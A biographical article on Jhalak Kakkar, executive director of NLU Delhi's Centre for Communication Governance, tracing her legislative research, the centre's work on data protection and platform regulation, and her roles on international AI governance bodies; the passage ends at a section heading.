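# Jhalak Kakkar: Career, Research and Public Roles in AI Governance

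## Education, early career and the path to leading the centre

Jhalak M. Kakkar is an Indian lawyer who works on the regulation of data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. She is a visiting professor at National Law University Delhi and executive director of its Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), which researches information law and policy. She also sits on several international boards and expert groups.

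Nearly everything public about her career comes from short biographical notes that she or the institutions she worked with supplied. The notes agree that she earned a law degree in Kolkata, briefed Indian legislators in her first job, completed a master's degree and then a research stay at Harvard Law School, and then joined CCG. They give almost no dates, but the papers she signed in her first job and the opening pages of a 2022 book establish a few.

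### The centre and its university

National Law University Delhi was founded in 2008 and CCG in 2013. CCG described itself as five years old in a July 2017 job advertisement, Legally India's *Call for Applications*, which would mean it was founded in 2012, but the university and the centre's later publications give 2013. CCG is one of several specialist centres at the university. Punia, Mohan and colleagues (2022) list others on intellectual property, corporate law and criminology in *Emerging Trends in Data Governance*, a book of essays that Kakkar co-edited.

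According to National Law University Delhi's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*, the centre aims to get Indian law schools to engage more with information law and to improve policymaking. One of its two teams, Technology and Society, which Kakkar once managed, covers free speech, assembly and privacy online. The other, Technology and National Security, works on cybersecurity and on how international and domestic law apply to cyber conflict. Besides academic research, the centre sends comments to ministries and regulators, runs courses and workshops, and helps lawyers with court cases. In its own statement of aims, the centre also says that India has a shortage of people who could contribute to technology policy and that it wants to train some.

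The university credits the centre with influencing two well-known Indian disputes. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had made some online speech a crime. Lawyers in the case gave the court a CCG report on online intermediaries, meaning companies that carry other people's content. In the dispute over net neutrality, India's telecoms regulator used language from a CCG submission in its rules on differential pricing (charging users different rates for different online content). Both claims can be checked against the documents, but this is the university's account of its own centre, and a court or regulator might weigh the contribution differently.

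National Law University Delhi names India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Omidyar Network and the United Nations Development Programme as funders of CCG. The centre also comments on the ministry's drafts, and the university lists three such submissions from 2019 and 2020, on the rules for online intermediaries, open data and non-personal data. The university gives no amounts for any funder, so it is unclear how much the centre depends on any one of them.

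### Kolkata and PRS Legislative Research

Kakkar took a five-year integrated degree in social science and law at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata. No public profile gives the years she studied there.

Kakkar began her career at PRS Legislative Research, a New Delhi organisation that gives Indian legislators non-partisan analysis of bills, budgets and policy. PRS was then fairly young, having been founded in 2005, according to its page *M R Madhavan*. The fullest account of her time there is the Centre for Communication Governance's online profile, *Jhalak M. Kakkar*. She spent six years at PRS, starting as an analyst on the research team, where she followed legislation, budgets and policy on science, technology, strategic affairs and natural resources. She later led the organisation's work with Members of Parliament, briefing them on matters before the house.

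Several of her papers are still on the PRS website, and they show what an analyst's job involved. The basic product was the bill summary, a short plain-language account of what a bill would do. Kakkar's *Coal Regulatory Authority of India Bill, 2013* (2014) is typical. The coal minister introduced the bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, on 13 December 2013, and her summary is dated 9 January 2014. It first explains that the new regulator would set the principles for pricing coal, specify how to test its quality, lay down performance standards and settle disputes between companies. It then covers membership, appeals and penalties. A committee under the Cabinet Secretary would select the chairperson and four members. Appeals would go to the existing electricity tribunal and then to the Supreme Court. The penalty for breaking the regulator's rules would be up to 250 million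 rupees, plus a million rupees for each day the breach continued.

Kakkar doesn't say whether the provisions are a good idea, but she puts the important ones in the summary, where a busy reader will find them. An MP who read only the summary would learn that the regulator could set the method for pricing coal, and that the central government could issue binding policy directives to it on supply. This gave MPs material for debating how independent the regulator would really be. At the end of the paper, PRS states that the opinions are the author's own and that the author wrote without regard to the views of possible recipients.

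Kakkar's work followed the parliamentary calendar and sometimes had to be done quickly. Kakkar's *The Coal Mines (Conservation and Development) Amendment Bill, 2012* (2012) came out four days after the coal minister introduced the bill on 22 November 2012. Kakkar's *The Wild Life (Protection) Amendment Bill, 2013* (2013) came out fifteen days after that bill's introduction.

She also followed a bill after its introduction. In August 2012, the defence minister introduced a bill in the upper house on the Armed Forces Tribunal, which hears service disputes and complaints from military personnel. The bill went to the parliamentary committee on defence two weeks later, and Kakkar's *The Armed Forces Tribunal (Amendment) Bill, 2012* (2012) set out its contents that October. The committee presented its report on 20 March 2013, and Kakkar's summary of it, also titled *The Armed Forces Tribunal (Amendment)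 Bill, 2012* (2013), is dated the following day.

PRS summarised new bills for members. It also published longer legislative briefs, which could include the committee's views on a bill. *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority Bill, 2011* (2012), a brief by Kakkar's colleague Kalra on a proposed nuclear safety regulator, appeared a year after the bill was introduced and six months after the committee reported on it.

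Kakkar also wrote for the public on the blog of PRS Legislative Research, where her posts tend to start from something in the news and explain the procedure behind it. When the President issued an ordinance on criminal law in February 2013, she explained what an ordinance is, how the government makes one and how often it uses the power. Another post covered the government's decision to take coal blocks back from companies, the history of the policy and the criteria that an official review group had applied. A third discussed whether anyone could appeal against a forest clearance. Her post *Bill to amend regulation of chemical weapons passed by Parliament* first described the treaty that the Indian law puts into effect, and then the amendment.

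These papers cover coal, forests, weapons and the armed forces, which fits the natural resources and strategic affairs part of her brief. None is about the internet, data or AI. Like her later work, though, they belong to the stage when a draft law can still be changed and someone has to explain it to the legislators who will vote on it.

The earliest paper under her full name is from October 2012. The PRS Legislative Research blog has a joint post by "Rohit and Jhalak" next to one from the last days of December 2011, so she was probably there by then. The coal regulator summary shows that she was still there in January 2014. If the six years ran without a break, they began between early 2008 and the end of 2011 and ended between early 2014 and the end of 2017.

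The 2022 book and *Jhalak Mrignayani*, a speaker profile from the data protection conference CPDP that uses her middle name, both describe Kakkar as a former programme manager at PRS. The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) uses the same title for a job she held there. These look like two separate posts rather than a mistake in one profile, though nobody explains which of her duties at PRS the title covered.

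### Harvard

Kakkar took her LLM, a postgraduate law degree, at Harvard Law School on a Fulbright-Nehru Master's Fellowship, which sends Indian graduates to American universities. She was later a visiting researcher at the school. Lawfare's *Jhalak M. Kakkar*, a contributor's note from that time, already lists the LLM among her qualifications. None of the profiles makes clear whether she stayed on after the degree or left and came back.

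As a visiting researcher, she studied the governance of AI and the regulation of fintech (financial services built on new technology) and blockchain (the shared digital ledgers that underlie cryptocurrencies). This is the first mention of AI in this account of her career, though her work at PRS had included science and technology policy as well as coal bills. No paper or thesis from her time at Harvard has come to light that shows what she argued.

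According to the Centre for Communication Governance, Kakkar was an editor on the law school's journal of law and technology and a founding board member of the HLS Blockchain and Fintech Initiative, whose board she has since advised. Students run the journal, so she probably edited it during her LLM year.

Her connection with Lawfare, an American publication on national security law and policy, is less clear. According to her contributor's note, she works at the intersection of democracy and technology, but the note has no article attached. She may have written or co-written one piece there.

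### From programme manager to executive director

The people who led CCG before Kakkar built its reputation on free speech and the liability of internet companies. Chinmayi Arun was research director by September 2014, when Legally India's *Open learning* (2014) reported the launch of the centre's online reading lists on media law. She was also an assistant professor at the university and, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Chinmayi Arun*, lead author of the India report in an international study of online intermediaries. That report reached the Supreme Court in the section 66A case. Her co-author was Sarvjeet Singh, who was a senior fellow and project manager at the centre in 2016, according to APrIGF's *Sarvjeet Singh*, a speaker's profile from an Asia-Pacific internet governance forum. He was the centre's director by 2019.

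Arun had earlier taught at the Kolkata university where Kakkar earned her degree, but no source shows that Arun taught Kakkar or brought her to Delhi.

Kakkar came to CCG after Harvard and at some point managed the Technology and Society team. The two largest gaps in her public record are the dates she joined the centre and became its executive director. The firm evidence for the second date is the imprint page of Punia and colleagues' *Emerging Trends in Data Governance*, which lists her as executive director. The book's introduction discusses a draft policy that the government released in mid-2022, so it went to press no earlier than that. Singh was director in 2019, so Kakkar took over at some point in the roughly three years between.

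There is weak evidence that the handover came after the middle of 2020. National Law University Delhi's list of the centre's public commentary includes a newspaper article by Singh from 13 May 2020, which suggests that he was still with CCG that spring. The list runs to December 2020 and has nothing by Kakkar. However, the university presents the list as a selection, Singh could have given up the directorship before he left, and a programme manager can be busy without publishing.

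No public source shows how the university or the centre chose Kakkar, whether there was a competition for the post, or whether anyone else held it between Singh and her.

Her profiles do not confirm whether she still holds the post in late 2026. Her Tech Policy Press author page, *Jhalak M. Kakkar*, and the university's staff table both name her as executive director, but neither is dated. The table is weaker evidence because the publications list on the same page stops at 2020, so the university clearly does not update the whole page.

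The staff table lists Daniel Mathew, the faculty director, above Kakkar. The university does not explain how their jobs differ. Punia and colleagues call him "Faculty Advisor" in 2022, and their imprint page lists him between the vice chancellor, as patron, and Kakkar. Either his title changed afterwards or the centre uses the two titles interchangeably. The Centre for Communication Governance says Kakkar leads its academic and policy research. Mathew probably answers for the centre within the university's faculty while she runs its daily work, but this is an inference from their titles, and it does not establish who decides on money, hiring or what the centre says in public.

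Kakkar was already a visiting professor in 2022, and her United Nations Development Programme author page, *Jhalak Kakkar*, lists the post alongside her directorship. None of the profiles names a course she teaches to the university's students. The teaching that the Centre for Communication Governance mentions took place in summer schools, workshops and a UNESCO online course for judges on AI and the rule of law.

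## Research and colleagues at the centre

Kakkar shares credit for nearly everything she has published at the centre. She has co-edited a book, co-written articles and a handbook chapter, and edited her staff's comments to the government on draft laws. Shashank Mohan, now the centre's associate director, is credited alongside her most often. He was there by May 2020, when he published an article criticising Aarogya Setu, the government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, according to National Law University Delhi's list of the centre's work.

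### The 2022 book on data governance

Kakkar edited *Emerging Trends in Data Governance* with Mohan, Swati Punia and Vrinda Bhandari. It has eight essays by academics and professionals who work on data and privacy in India. Her only writing in it is the introduction, which she wrote with Punia and Mohan. Punia is listed first on both the book and the introduction, so she may have led the project.

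India still had no separate data protection law when they wrote. PRS Legislative Research, Kakkar's former employer, said in a brief that the Information Technology Act of 2000 governed the use of personal data, and that the government set up an expert committee in 2017 to look into better rules. Several draft bills followed, including one released for consultation in 2022, which the introduction mentions. On 28 November, *Resisting the Leviathan* (Burman, 2022) described that draft as recently released, so the editors were probably still working late that year.

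In the introduction, Punia and colleagues argue that data protection laws rely too heavily on individual consent. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the best-known such law, each person has rights over their data, and their consent is often needed before anyone uses it. Punia and colleagues think experience with the regulation has shown that these rights and consent requirements do little to narrow the gap in power and knowledge between people and the organisations that hold their data. They also see the debate moving towards non-personal data, which does not identify anyone.

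Kakkar and her co-authors asked the contributors how the rights of a group should fit with those of its members, and what could build trust if consent does not. They also asked where personal data ends and non-personal data begins, and how to value either. The introduction mostly summarises the contributors' answers, so it shows more clearly what she and her co-authors thought worth asking than what they would do.

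Smriti Parsheera's essay on consent examines the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a technical system for managing consent that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, proposed in 2020. She argues that people tire of consent requests and can't easily find or read privacy policies, so a better tool for giving consent offers them little real control. She adds that people also gain power when less data about them exists. She warns the state against endorsing a single model for managing consent, since that could stop better ones from developing.

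Two other essays differ on groups. Arindrajit Basu and Amber Sinha think a group can be a useful go-between for enforcing rights, but the rights should stay with individuals, who should prevail if the two conflict. If a farmers' cooperative wanted to share its members' crop data and one member refused, they would presumably side with the member. They consider groups created by an algorithm a harder case, and argue that the algorithm has to be open to inspection before anyone can work out what rights such a group has.

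Kritika Bhardwaj, who had written for the centre in 2019 and 2020, and Siddharth Peter de Souza go further and want every data law to include the rights of communities, which may form around work, needs or a social cause as well as identity. They also want members to know where their data goes and how its use affects them. The two warn lawmakers against making communities too formal, because these groups change and dissolve. But a regulator has to know who belongs to a community before it can enforce that community's rights, and a looser definition makes that harder.

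The essay closest to AI policy is Vidushi Marda's, on software that purportedly detects people's emotions. She argues for rejecting such software altogether, including its design and testing.

Burman, writing for the think tank Carnegie India, was much happier with the government's direction. He called the 2022 draft bill pragmatic and thought it balanced privacy against the economic use of data better than its predecessor had. His view does not contradict the complaint made by Kakkar and her co-authors, since a bill can strike a good balance within a model that is too narrow. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and it is limited to personal data.

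### Data protection after the book

In October 2023, Kakkar wrote an article for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), *Legal identity and data protection in modern societies*, about what a data protection law should contain. UNDP's author pages for Kakkar and Aishwarya Giridhar, a project manager at the centre, both list the article, so Giridhar was a co-author (UNDP, *Aishwarya Giridhar*). The article introduces *Drafting Data Protection Legislation*, a longer guide by the centre and UNDP, and names no individual authors for the guide.

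Legal identity is a state's recognition that a person exists, for example through birth registration. People need it to claim many rights and benefits. To provide it, governments collect names, birth dates and addresses, and some, including India's, also collect fingerprints or iris scans. Agencies then share these records, which makes services more convenient but raises the risk of leaks and surveillance. The article mainly recommends a strong data protection law, with an independent regulator that can act against offenders. Because states will want exemptions for national security or policing, it recommends keeping these narrow and proportionate to their purpose.

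A draft UNLIA agenda also lists Kakkar and Giridhar as presenting a "legislative guide" on data protection, probably the same one, at a United Nations webinar on legal identity. Since the agenda is a draft, the talk may not have gone ahead as planned.

The centre raised state exemptions again when it commented on the draft rules for implementing India's new Act. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the draft on 3 January 2025 and asked for comments by 18 February, a deadline it later extended to 5 March. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, said the draft drew on wide consultation and on practice in other countries. It also defended details such as letting an organisation under investigation end the case by promising to change its conduct, if the data protection board accepted the promise. The government presented this as a fair balance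 between citizens' rights and the interests of those who process data.

*Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) briefly summarises the Centre for Communication Governance's submission on the rules. The centre welcomed them but listed "critical gaps" concerning children's data, notices to people, how long organisations keep data, exemptions for state agencies, and consent managers (services through which people give and withdraw consent). It asked for a clear timetable, but the summary does not include the wording it wanted for the rules. No authors are named, so Kakkar's only certain connection with the comments is as head of the centre.

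Industry lawyers also worried about timing. In *CIPL Submits Response to India's Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* (2025), the law firm Hunton says its policy centre asked the ministry to phase in the rules because the requirements on verifiable consent and consent managers were technically complex.

The ministry issued the final rules on 14 November 2025, a little over eight months after comments closed. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) reports that the ministry held consultations in seven cities. So many people commented that it would be hard to credit any change to the centre without seeing its full submission and the ministry's reasons.

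### Social networks, the podcast and the 2026 platform rules

Kakkar also wrote a chapter on the power of large online platforms, with Sachin Dhawan and Fawaz Shaheen, for the *Routledge Handbook of Social Media, Law and Society*. The centre at National Law University Delhi publicised the chapter from its account in October 2025. The three write that a few companies control most personal social networking. To address this, they propose interoperability, which would let people on one service communicate with people on another, as they already can with email. Someone could then leave a dominant network without losing touch with friends there, which would give smaller rivals a better chance.

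She discussed related questions on the CCG Tech Podcast, which she and Mohan hosted in its first season. In the Centre for Communication Governance's *Ep.11 The Internet* (2023), they interviewed Apar Gupta, a lawyer who had led the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, about his part in the 2015 campaign for net neutrality and about internet shutdowns and the blocking of individual apps. The telecoms regulator had recently revived the neutrality debate by asking for views on regulating online messaging and calling services. Kakkar does not host every episode. In the Centre for Communication Governance's *Ep.02 Truth Sleuths* (2024), from the second season, Aishwarya and Fawaz, evidently Aishwarya Giridhar and Fawaz Shaheen, talked to a fact-checker about misinformation.

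The centre's most detailed recent submission concerns the government's power over platforms. Under the "safe harbour" in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, online intermediaries are not liable for what their users post as long as they meet certain duties of care. On 30 March 2026, the ministry proposed a new Rule 3(4), which would add a duty to follow any clarification, advisory, code of practice or similar document that the ministry issued about the existing rules. A company that ignored one could lose its protection.

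In *CCG NLUD's Written Submission* (2026), Torsha Sarkar, Palash Srivastava, Seerat Jabeen and Nimeshika Dandabathula argued that the ministry had no power to make this rule. Mohan and Kakkar reviewed and edited the submission. It argued that the Act lets the government make rules about the care an intermediary should take, but that Rule 3(4) would go further than Parliament allowed by making documents binding before anyone had written them. It also cited a Bombay High Court decision that an earlier amendment, which had created a government fact-checking unit, went beyond the same rule-making power.

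They also object to the procedure. The government must lay every rule under the Act before both houses of Parliament, but it need not lay advisories, so Rule 3(4) would let the ministry impose new duties without showing them to Parliament. This looks like their strongest point, because it holds however carefully the ministry uses the power. The ministry could reply that Parliament would see Rule 3(4) itself, and that later advisories would only explain duties already in the rules. But the draft covers "interpretation" as well as implementation, so the ministry would decide what those duties mean without immediate court oversight.

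Another part of the argument is less convincing. Sarkar and colleagues say that, since the *Shreya Singhal* judgment, intermediaries have had to act only on a court order or a government "notification", and that the Constitution counts notifications as law, while advisories are only guidance. But section 79 uses the phrase "being notified" about unlawful material, which could just mean that the government has told the company about it. Their narrower reading is easier to defend: the section deals with particular content and a particular company, whereas an advisory could apply to a whole class of companies.

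As safeguards, the draft would require each document to be in writing and have a specific basis in law. The documents would not have to be public, and Sarkar and colleagues worry that companies would remove lawful posts to be safe. They suggest no alternative wording and presumably want the ministry to drop the rule, since they consider it unlawful in both substance and procedure. They say other parts of the draft also raise serious concerns for digital media, but leave those aside.

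Other critics were blunter. In a statement published by NewsClick (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation said the ministry should withdraw the draft and seek any new powers through Parliament. It said the ministry had presented the changes as "clarificatory and procedural". Lakra (2026), in *Decoding the Amendments to India's IT Rules*, said they extended executive control over speech and targeted dissent. The centre made no such claim about motive in its submission, which is probably easier for officials to answer as a result.

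The ministry first gave the public until 14 April to comment. The centre's authors were still checking sources on 7 May, so either the ministry extended the deadline or the authors filed late. It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted, changed or dropped Rule 3(4).

The centre had raised this objection before. In January 2023, Vasudev Devadasan and Archit Lohani wrote its comments on an earlier set of amendments. They questioned whether the government could constitutionally make intermediaries look for unlawful content themselves, and criticised the design of the government's committees for hearing users' appeals.

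### Artificial intelligence

Rule 3(4) could matter for AI too. In March 2024, the ministry issued an advisory that tried to make platforms get its permission before releasing AI tools it considered unreliable. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* calls the advisory ill-conceived and reports that it followed a minister's comments about an answer Google's Gemini gave on Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Under the proposed rule, a platform that ignored a similar advisory could lose its safe harbour if the ministry found a legal basis for the advisory. Sarkar and colleagues use an instruction on deepfakes as an example.

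The government's general policy on AI is lighter. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, set out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". The government reasons that India can encourage innovation while still dealing with deepfakes, biased algorithms and threats to national security. Sinha, who contributed to the 2022 book, has contrasted this hands-off approach with the ministry's detailed proposals on synthetic media.

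There are no known comments by the centre on the guidelines. Its known submissions to the Indian government specifically about AI are older. In 2020, it commented on a telecoms department paper about an "Indian Artificial Intelligence Stack" and on NITI Aayog's draft *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*. NITI Aayog later published a paper by Satish and Syal (2021), in *Approach Document for India*, on putting principles for responsible AI into practice. The university's list gives only the titles of the centre's comments, so it is impossible to tell what the centre asked for or whether NITI Aayog listened. It is also uncertain whether Kakkar worked on the comments, because the date she joined the centre is unknown.

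More recently, she has taken part in Indian AI policy mostly through meetings. AI Spectrum India's *India Charts Techno-Legal Path for Responsible AI Governance* lists her at a roundtable with officials from the ministry and the government's scientific adviser's office before the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. The subject was "techno-legal" regulation, which builds legal requirements into the technology itself. In September 2025, she joined a Carnegie India discussion of priorities for the same summit, and was due to speak the following month on a panel about the use of AI in research.

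Her staff have worked on narrower problems. Rishiti Choudaha wrote on the centre's blog about outside audits of AI systems, which lack common standards. At an Asia-Pacific internet governance forum, Sarkar led a session on how well language models moderate content in languages with little data. The centre has also sent recommendations on AI to the United Nations, in its *Written Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, through a coalition it leads with the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics, investors and civil society groups.

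## Board seats and expert groups

Kakkar also sits on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), the centre's partner in that coalition. GNI promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry, and its board sets strategy and oversees operations. The seat gives her more formal authority than most of her other outside roles, in which she has advised, reviewed or taught.

### The Global Network Initiative

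The Global Network Initiative (GNI) calls its four groups of members constituencies. Its *Board of Directors* lists twelve representatives of companies, six of civil society, four of academia and three of investors, plus an independent chair and vice chair. Civil society has three full members and three alternates, and academia has two of each, so these totals evidently include alternates, who presumably stand in for absent full members. If the companies' twelve places are also divided equally, companies have six full members, as many as the other constituencies combined. The chair could then settle a tie, assuming each full member has one vote.

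In March 2026, Kakkar was one of two full academic members. GNI listed the other, Eduardo Bertoni, as independent and Kakkar under the centre's name, so she probably represents the centre as a member organisation. The five full company members came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia and Orange.

Kakkar was an alternate on the Global Network Initiative (GNI) board before becoming a full member. The current board's term began in May 2024, shortly after GNI's membership passed 100. *GNI welcomes Board of Directors 2024-2027!* (2024) describes the members as elected and the bylaws as newly changed to make the board smaller and clarify its role. The Centre for Communication Governance still called Kakkar an alternate in November 2024 and September 2025, so she most likely became a full member between September 2025 and March 2026. The change could have come earlier if the centre was slow to update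 her profile. The term runs to 2027, so she probably still has the seat.

Companies may talk more openly inside such a body, which is one argument for including them. In 2022, GNI and the Brainbox Institute, a New Zealand consultancy, ran closed sessions in Stockholm and Washington, where GNI's companies, investors, academics and civil society groups discussed what stops companies and governments from being more open about how they use data. The Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency's *The year in review and plans for the future* (2022) calls these conversations "candid", but GNI's confidentiality rules limited what Brainbox could pass on. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the companies changed anything afterwards. The companies also help run a body that is supposed to press them to respect their users' rights.

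Kakkar's work at the centre doesn't consistently align with the companies' interests. Platforms would probably welcome the centre's objections to Rule 3(4), but Meta, which has a seat on the same board, could lose users under the interoperability that Kakkar, Dhawan and Shaheen propose.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Kakkar served as an outside expert for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. She belonged to the plenary, which brought GPAI's experts together, and to the working group on data governance. It is not clear who nominated her. In mid-2024, GPAI became part of the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

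The working group had about thirty participants, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance*. Most came from universities and research institutes, and one from OpenAI. The group collected evidence and ran projects on how to gather, share and delete data for AI in ways that respect human rights and support innovation and economic growth. The OECD lists Kakkar as a "Co-Lead", meaning that she co-led a project. Two other people chaired the group.

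Kakkar and Ching-Yi Liu of National Taiwan University led a project on when governments should give AI developers access to government data, such as health records or crop statistics. Nine researchers, most of them under contract to the project, wrote its first report. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) compared four cases in *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* and found little public information about others.

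In 2015, Britain's National Health Service gave DeepMind, an AI company, the personal health information of 1.6 million patients so it could build an app to diagnose acute kidney injury faster. The two organisations did not follow the existing safeguards, and when the project became public they faced a backlash and sanctions from oversight bodies. Adams and colleagues note that the health service focused much more on patients' consent in its later agreements with DeepMind.

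In Taiwan, people who use the government's Health Passbook app decide which outside companies can see their health records, and the government only checks that those companies meet its data rules. Adams and colleagues suggest this model for governments that are nervous about sharing data themselves. But it relies heavily on individual consent, which Kakkar and her co-editors had criticised in their 2022 book as a weak protection. Adams and colleagues partly recognise the problem, warning that giving people more control works only if they know and understand their rights.

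Nigeria used an algorithm to find poor city dwellers who qualified for cash payments during the pandemic. The government gave its welfare database to a contractor and also passed data to telephone companies, which helped identify more people. In Colombia, the government, an international organisation and farmers' groups pooled farming and climate data to build a chatbot that advises farmers. Adams and colleagues recommend starting with data that does not identify anyone, as Colombia did.

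From these cases and a review of existing rules, they drew eight principles. Four concern when to share data: the sharing should benefit the public, the AI system should be accountable, the people in the data should have a say, and the arrangement should be fair to different groups. The other four, on how to share it, cover transparency, security, sharing no more than necessary, and human rights. These principles can conflict. In Nigeria, for example, sharing more data helped reach more people who needed money, but the principle of sharing no more than necessary favors sharing less.

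The second phase turned the principles into a checklist for officials. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Rogerson, Rahim et al., 2024) guides government teams through three decisions: what problem the data should help solve, how to share it, and who will oversee the arrangement. The researchers tested a draft with a national agency in Uruguay, the Turkish president's digital office and the government of Jigawa State in Nigeria, then revised it.

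They also set two conditions that a team cannot meet alone: a legal framework for data sharing, including privacy law, and a regulator able to oversee it. India would have struggled to meet them when the checklist came out in November 2024, because the government had not yet issued the rules for its data protection Act.

Kakkar may have had little to do with this second phase. Rogerson and colleagues list her as a co-lead "on leave since June 2024", but don't say clearly whether she was on leave from the project or from the centre. By then the project had a third co-lead, Avik Sarkar of the Indian School of Business.

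Her leave began around the time GPAI joined the OECD. The experts finished projects they had already planned, but the member governments did not approve the resulting reports. This was a limited change, because the May 2024 report had already carried a notice that it gave the experts' personal opinions. The OECD now archives the reports, the latest of which is from June 2025. It is unclear what happened to the expert groups, or whether Kakkar has a place in whatever replaced them. Her author page at Tech Policy Press lists both GPAI roles in the present tense, but the page is undated, so it is safer to treat them as past.

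### The Broadband Commission

Kakkar's role in the United Nations Broadband Commission has ended, because the commission no longer exists. The UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, set it up in 2010 with Rwanda's president and the businessman Carlos Slim. According to the commission, its programme ended at the close of 2025.

Kakkar was an outside expert in the Broadband Commission's working group on AI capacity building, which studied what civil servants need to know about AI and digital technology. The heads of UNESCO and Nokia, the telecoms equipment company, chaired the group. Its members included the heads of several UN agencies, and dozens of outside experts contributed. The group interviewed policymakers and consulted experts in different regions, according to the commission's *What competencies do public sector officials need to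 enhance national digital transformations?* In one survey the group used, 78% of 32 African countries wanted training for government officials on AI governance.

The result was the Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants* (2022). It divides the skills into planning digital projects, using and governing data, and managing the work, with basic, medium and advanced levels for each. The data section covers privacy, law and the basics of AI, and is closest to Kakkar's field. Four other people wrote the report, and the commission thanks her among the experts and contributors. She may have supplied ideas or commented on drafts, but there is no way to tell which parts reflect her advice.

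Nokia's chief executive, Pekka Lundmark, argued in a foreword that businesses had to be partners in this work and make sure their AI was suitable for governments to use. He also wanted civil services to drop "risk-averse policymaking models". The health service's agreement with DeepMind shows why officials might want to keep some of that caution. Despite Nokia's role, the report includes advice that suppliers might dislike. It recommends that governments watch for lock-in, where they become too dependent on one company's products.

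### The Asian Dialogue on AI Governance

Microsoft has a larger role in the Asian Dialogue on AI Governance, which it funds. Singapore Management University runs the project, which held its first roundtable in January 2020. The centre was already an academic partner then, along with universities in Australia, China, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea. Kakkar takes part as an expert, and so does her colleague Nidhi Singh, according to a 2024 conference profile, *Nidhi Singh*, so the centre probably participates as an institution.

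Singapore Management University's *SMU-Microsoft Asian Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that the project was needed because Asia had no forum of its own for AI governance researchers. Universities in the United States and Europe, or bodies such as the OECD, led most international discussions. Jane Loo, a researcher at the university, made a similar point to Ang in *Amplifying the Asian perspectives on AI governance* and added that Asian views were scattered across the region.

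The dialogue consists mainly of workshops, each on one idea in AI policy. The centre helped organise one on fairness in New Delhi in March 2024, after others on accountability in Singapore and transparency in Auckland. Participants in Auckland applied transparency to hypothetical cases from healthcare and gig work. In May 2024, Ang said that a meeting on technical standards would follow in Seoul and that a report on the workshops was due by the end of that year. It is unclear whether the report was published or the dialogue still meets.

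The university openly includes industry's concerns among the dialogue's aims. According to Singapore Management University's *SMU-Microsoft Asian Dialogues on AI Governance*, Microsoft saw the proposed themes before the first roundtable. Its regional director of government affairs was listed in the opening session beside a Singaporean data protection regulator. But the university led the choice of themes, and participants could pick their own topics within them. Those arrangements make it harder for Microsoft to dictate conclusions, though researchers who depend on a company's money may still avoid topics that would embarrass it.

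### The transparency coalition

Companies have less say in the decisions of the Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency, which began in February 2022 under a Danish government programme on technology and democracy. The coalition brings together people who want better information about how online platforms work. Kakkar represents the centre on its steering group, which consists of ten research and civil society organisations, including GNI. The steering group supervises the Brainbox Institute, which runs the coalition day to day, and chooses a separate advisory group that includes officials, regulators and people from Google, Meta and TikTok. The advisers can comment on plans and drafts, but the steering group does not have to follow their advice.

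Omidyar Network, which also funds the centre, paid for the Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency, but Meta and Google provided the first funding for the wider project it belonged to. The coalition argues that bringing different groups together helps, because badly designed transparency rules could produce information that nobody can use. It also says governments should be open about their dealings with technology companies.

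By the end of 2022, the coalition had about 70 members and had written a briefing for the European Commission on outside audits of platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Members did not have to endorse its publications, so Kakkar's seat doesn't mean she agreed with the briefing. Brainbox and GNI also built an online directory of transparency projects, according to a Tech Policy Press profile of Brainbox's director, *Tom Barraclough*.

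The coalition had funding only until June 2023 but continued after that. *Event Summary* (Ross, 2024) describes a public event that the coalition held with GNI in April 2024 on making transparency useful in poorer countries. It is uncertain whether the coalition is still active.

### Teaching judges, and the Indian government

The UNESCO course that Kakkar taught on was free and open to judges, prosecutors and other court staff. UNESCO ran it with partners including The Future Society, a think tank, and the National Judicial College, an American school for judges. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government website, the course was available in seven languages and had 20 speakers. In an earlier UNESCO survey of 1,265 people who work in justice systems, 85% said they wanted to learn about subjects such as how AI works and how courts use it.

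The course's six parts covered subjects including online courts, biased algorithms and human rights. UNESCO (2022) left out one large topic, whether the law itself needs to change because of AI. A specialist led each part, with up to three guests, but it is not known which part Kakkar taught. Her teaching on the course is probably over, because UNESCO has since started a newer one with the University of Oxford. Exeter College (2026) describes the newer course as free for up to 100,000 judges and court staff.

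The centre's profile of Kakkar lists policy comments to the Indian government but no seat on a government committee. Anyone could respond to the ministry's consultations on data protection and online platforms, and the ministry was free to ignore the responses.

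## The project on participation in AI governance

As with those consultations, governments at international meetings on AI can listen to outsiders and then ignore them. In 2025, CCG and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) launched a project to change this, Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). It aims to give academics and civil society groups, especially those from the Global South, more influence over international AI policy. According to GNI, the immediate goal was more influence at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Kakkar writes her articles for the project with GNI's executive director, Jason Pielemeier, and its managing director, Elonnai Hickok.

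### Before the summit

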